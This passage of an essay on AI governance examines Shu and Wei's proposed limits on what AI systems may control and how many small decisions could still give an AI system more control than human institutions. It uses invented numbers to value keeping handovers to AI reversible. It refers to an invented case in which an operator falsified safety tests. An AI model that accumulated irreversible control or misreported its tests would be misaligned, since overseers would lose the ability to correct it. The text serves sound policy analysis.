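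The two years would help only if someone checked a sample of the grants during that time. Otherwise the state would unsettle people for two years and learn nothing from it.

### Three limits on what AI may control

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, would make reversibility the main aim of AI safety. They argue that nobody can realistically prove that an advanced AI system will always be right, so institutions should make sure that no single system can cause irreversible harm. They propose three boundaries for AI systems. The systems should have no authority to make decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as using force or shutting down critical infrastructure. The systems should not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, energy systems or large groups of computers. And they should not expand their own abilities or permissions faster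 than a small fixed rate without outside approval.

Shu and Wei point out that a low error rate can be misleading when a system makes many decisions. If each decision has probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in *N* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million and *N* is a million, that chance is about 63 per cent. Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, so their errors may not be independent. Losses might then be less frequent but much larger.

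The second boundary would have stopped the invented state from giving the operator direct control of its grid, which was the most dangerous part of the trust handover. This is a strong point in the proposal's favour, because a state can apply the rule without knowing whether the system is honest.

The paper's central theorem is less convincing. Shu and Wei measure a system's control by multiplying the number of decisions it makes, their average impact, how widely they spread, and the share that take effect without anyone really being able to reverse them. They claim that if all three boundaries hold, some human institution will always have more control than any AI system.

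Their proof does not establish this. The boundaries limit which decisions a system can make, but not how many. Suppose a parliament makes 100 decisions a year with an impact of 1,000 each, and an AI system makes 10 million with an impact of 0.1 each. If the other two factors are equal, the parliament scores 100,000 and the system 1 million. The third boundary also permits slow growth, which can exceed any limit given enough time. The proof avoids this problem by relying on the requirement that people still approve the most important actions, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

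An official can reverse almost any single benefit decision, so a system that makes only these decisions could stay within all three boundaries. But the invented state could no longer reverse the arrangement as a whole, because it made 9,800 officials redundant while the system made ordinary decisions. Shu and Wei describe how organisations cut the staff who review decisions, forget how to handle exceptions and redesign other work around the system, and how each step seems reasonable at the time. None of their boundaries prevents this. A fourth boundary could forbid a government from cutting its staff below the number it needs to rebuild within a fixed time.

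Shu and Wei acknowledge that their model is theoretical and still needs to be calibrated for particular sectors. They suggest measuring how often people override AI systems. This would be easy, but a low rate could mean either that the system is good or that reviewers have stopped checking its work.

### What is it worth to be able to change course?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. A government that leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but if it builds now it can't restore the wilderness. If it expects to learn more in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. This value exists even if the government doesn't mind taking risks.

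A calculation with invented numbers shows how this applies to a handover. Suppose a good handover is worth 100. A bad one costs 400 if it is permanent, but only 50 if the state can reverse it. The safeguards that make it reversible cost 15, whether or not the state ever uses them. If *p* is the chance that the handover turns out badly, the expected values are:

permanent handover: 100 × (1 − *p*) − 400 × *p* = 100 − 500*p*

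reversible handover: 100 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* − 15 = 85 − 150*p*

The reversible version is better when 350*p* is greater than 15, which means when *p* is above 15/350, or about 4.3 per cent.

| Chance of a bad outcome | Permanent handover | Reversible handover | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | 82 | Permanent |
| 10% | 50 | 70 | Reversible |
| 30% | −50 | 40 | Reversible |
| 60% | −200 | −5 | No handover |

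A permanent handover is worse than none once the chance of a bad outcome passes 20 per cent. The safeguards raise that threshold to about 57 per cent. People who want governments to use more AI therefore also have a reason to support reversibility, because a careful government would accept some reversible handovers that it would refuse if they were permanent.

The threshold is lower when more is at stake. If a permanent failure cost 4,000 instead of 400, the safeguards would be worth buying at any chance above about 0.4 per cent.

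All of this assumes that the state notices the problem and that the safeguards work. If the safeguards worked only half the time, the threshold would double to about 8.6 per cent. If they worked less than about 21 per cent of the time, they would never be the best choice, and the state should either hand over power without paying for them or refuse the handover. An exit plan that nobody has rehearsed could easily be that unreliable.

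### When rivals won't wait

Competition makes it more expensive to keep a handover reversible. A state that keeps a reserve of officials and introduces AI slowly may lose business to a neighbour that does neither. If the lost business raised the total cost of the safeguards from 15 to 60, they would be worthwhile only when the chance of a bad outcome was above 17 per cent.

Redwood Research expects that avoiding deference to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive as systems improve. The author thinks that very rushed people may have no better strategy than full deference, though buying more time for safety work would be much better. Even then, the author wants the AI systems to keep options open and leave people in control of long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth.

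Keeping a handover reversible is much less of a disadvantage if rivals accept the same safeguards. Every bank covered by DORA has to pay for exit plans, so none of them falls behind the others by having one. Governments could agree on minimum staff numbers for power grids and benefits systems. Each would be tempted to cheat, but other countries could inspect staff numbers and rehearsals fairly easily, at least compared with the inner workings of an AI model.

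Governments also have to act while people disagree about *p*. Suppose one group of ministers puts it at 2 per cent and another at 10 per cent. A reversible handover is worth 8 less than a permanent one if the first group is right, and 20 more if the second is. A cabinet that found both views equally plausible would use 6 per cent, at which a reversible handover is worth 76 and a permanent one 70. People can therefore support the safeguards while thinking that the handover will probably go well.

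They would still have to agree on what counts as a bad outcome. Someone who thinks AI would govern more wisely than people might say the real danger is a future government taking power back for selfish reasons. That person would see reversibility as partly harmful, so a better estimate of *p* would not settle the disagreement.

The operator benefits from a low estimate of the chance of failure, and in the invented case it falsified the tests on which ministers would have based their own estimate. Ministers could ask the operator to back its figure by promising to cover the difference in cost between a permanent failure and a reversible one, which is 350. If the operator really believed the chance was 1 per cent, it would expect the promise to cost it 3.5 on average. If it demanded 50, ministers would have reason to doubt its figure. A low price would be weaker evidence that the figure was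 right, because a company that expected a serious failure to bankrupt it anyway could promise almost any amount.
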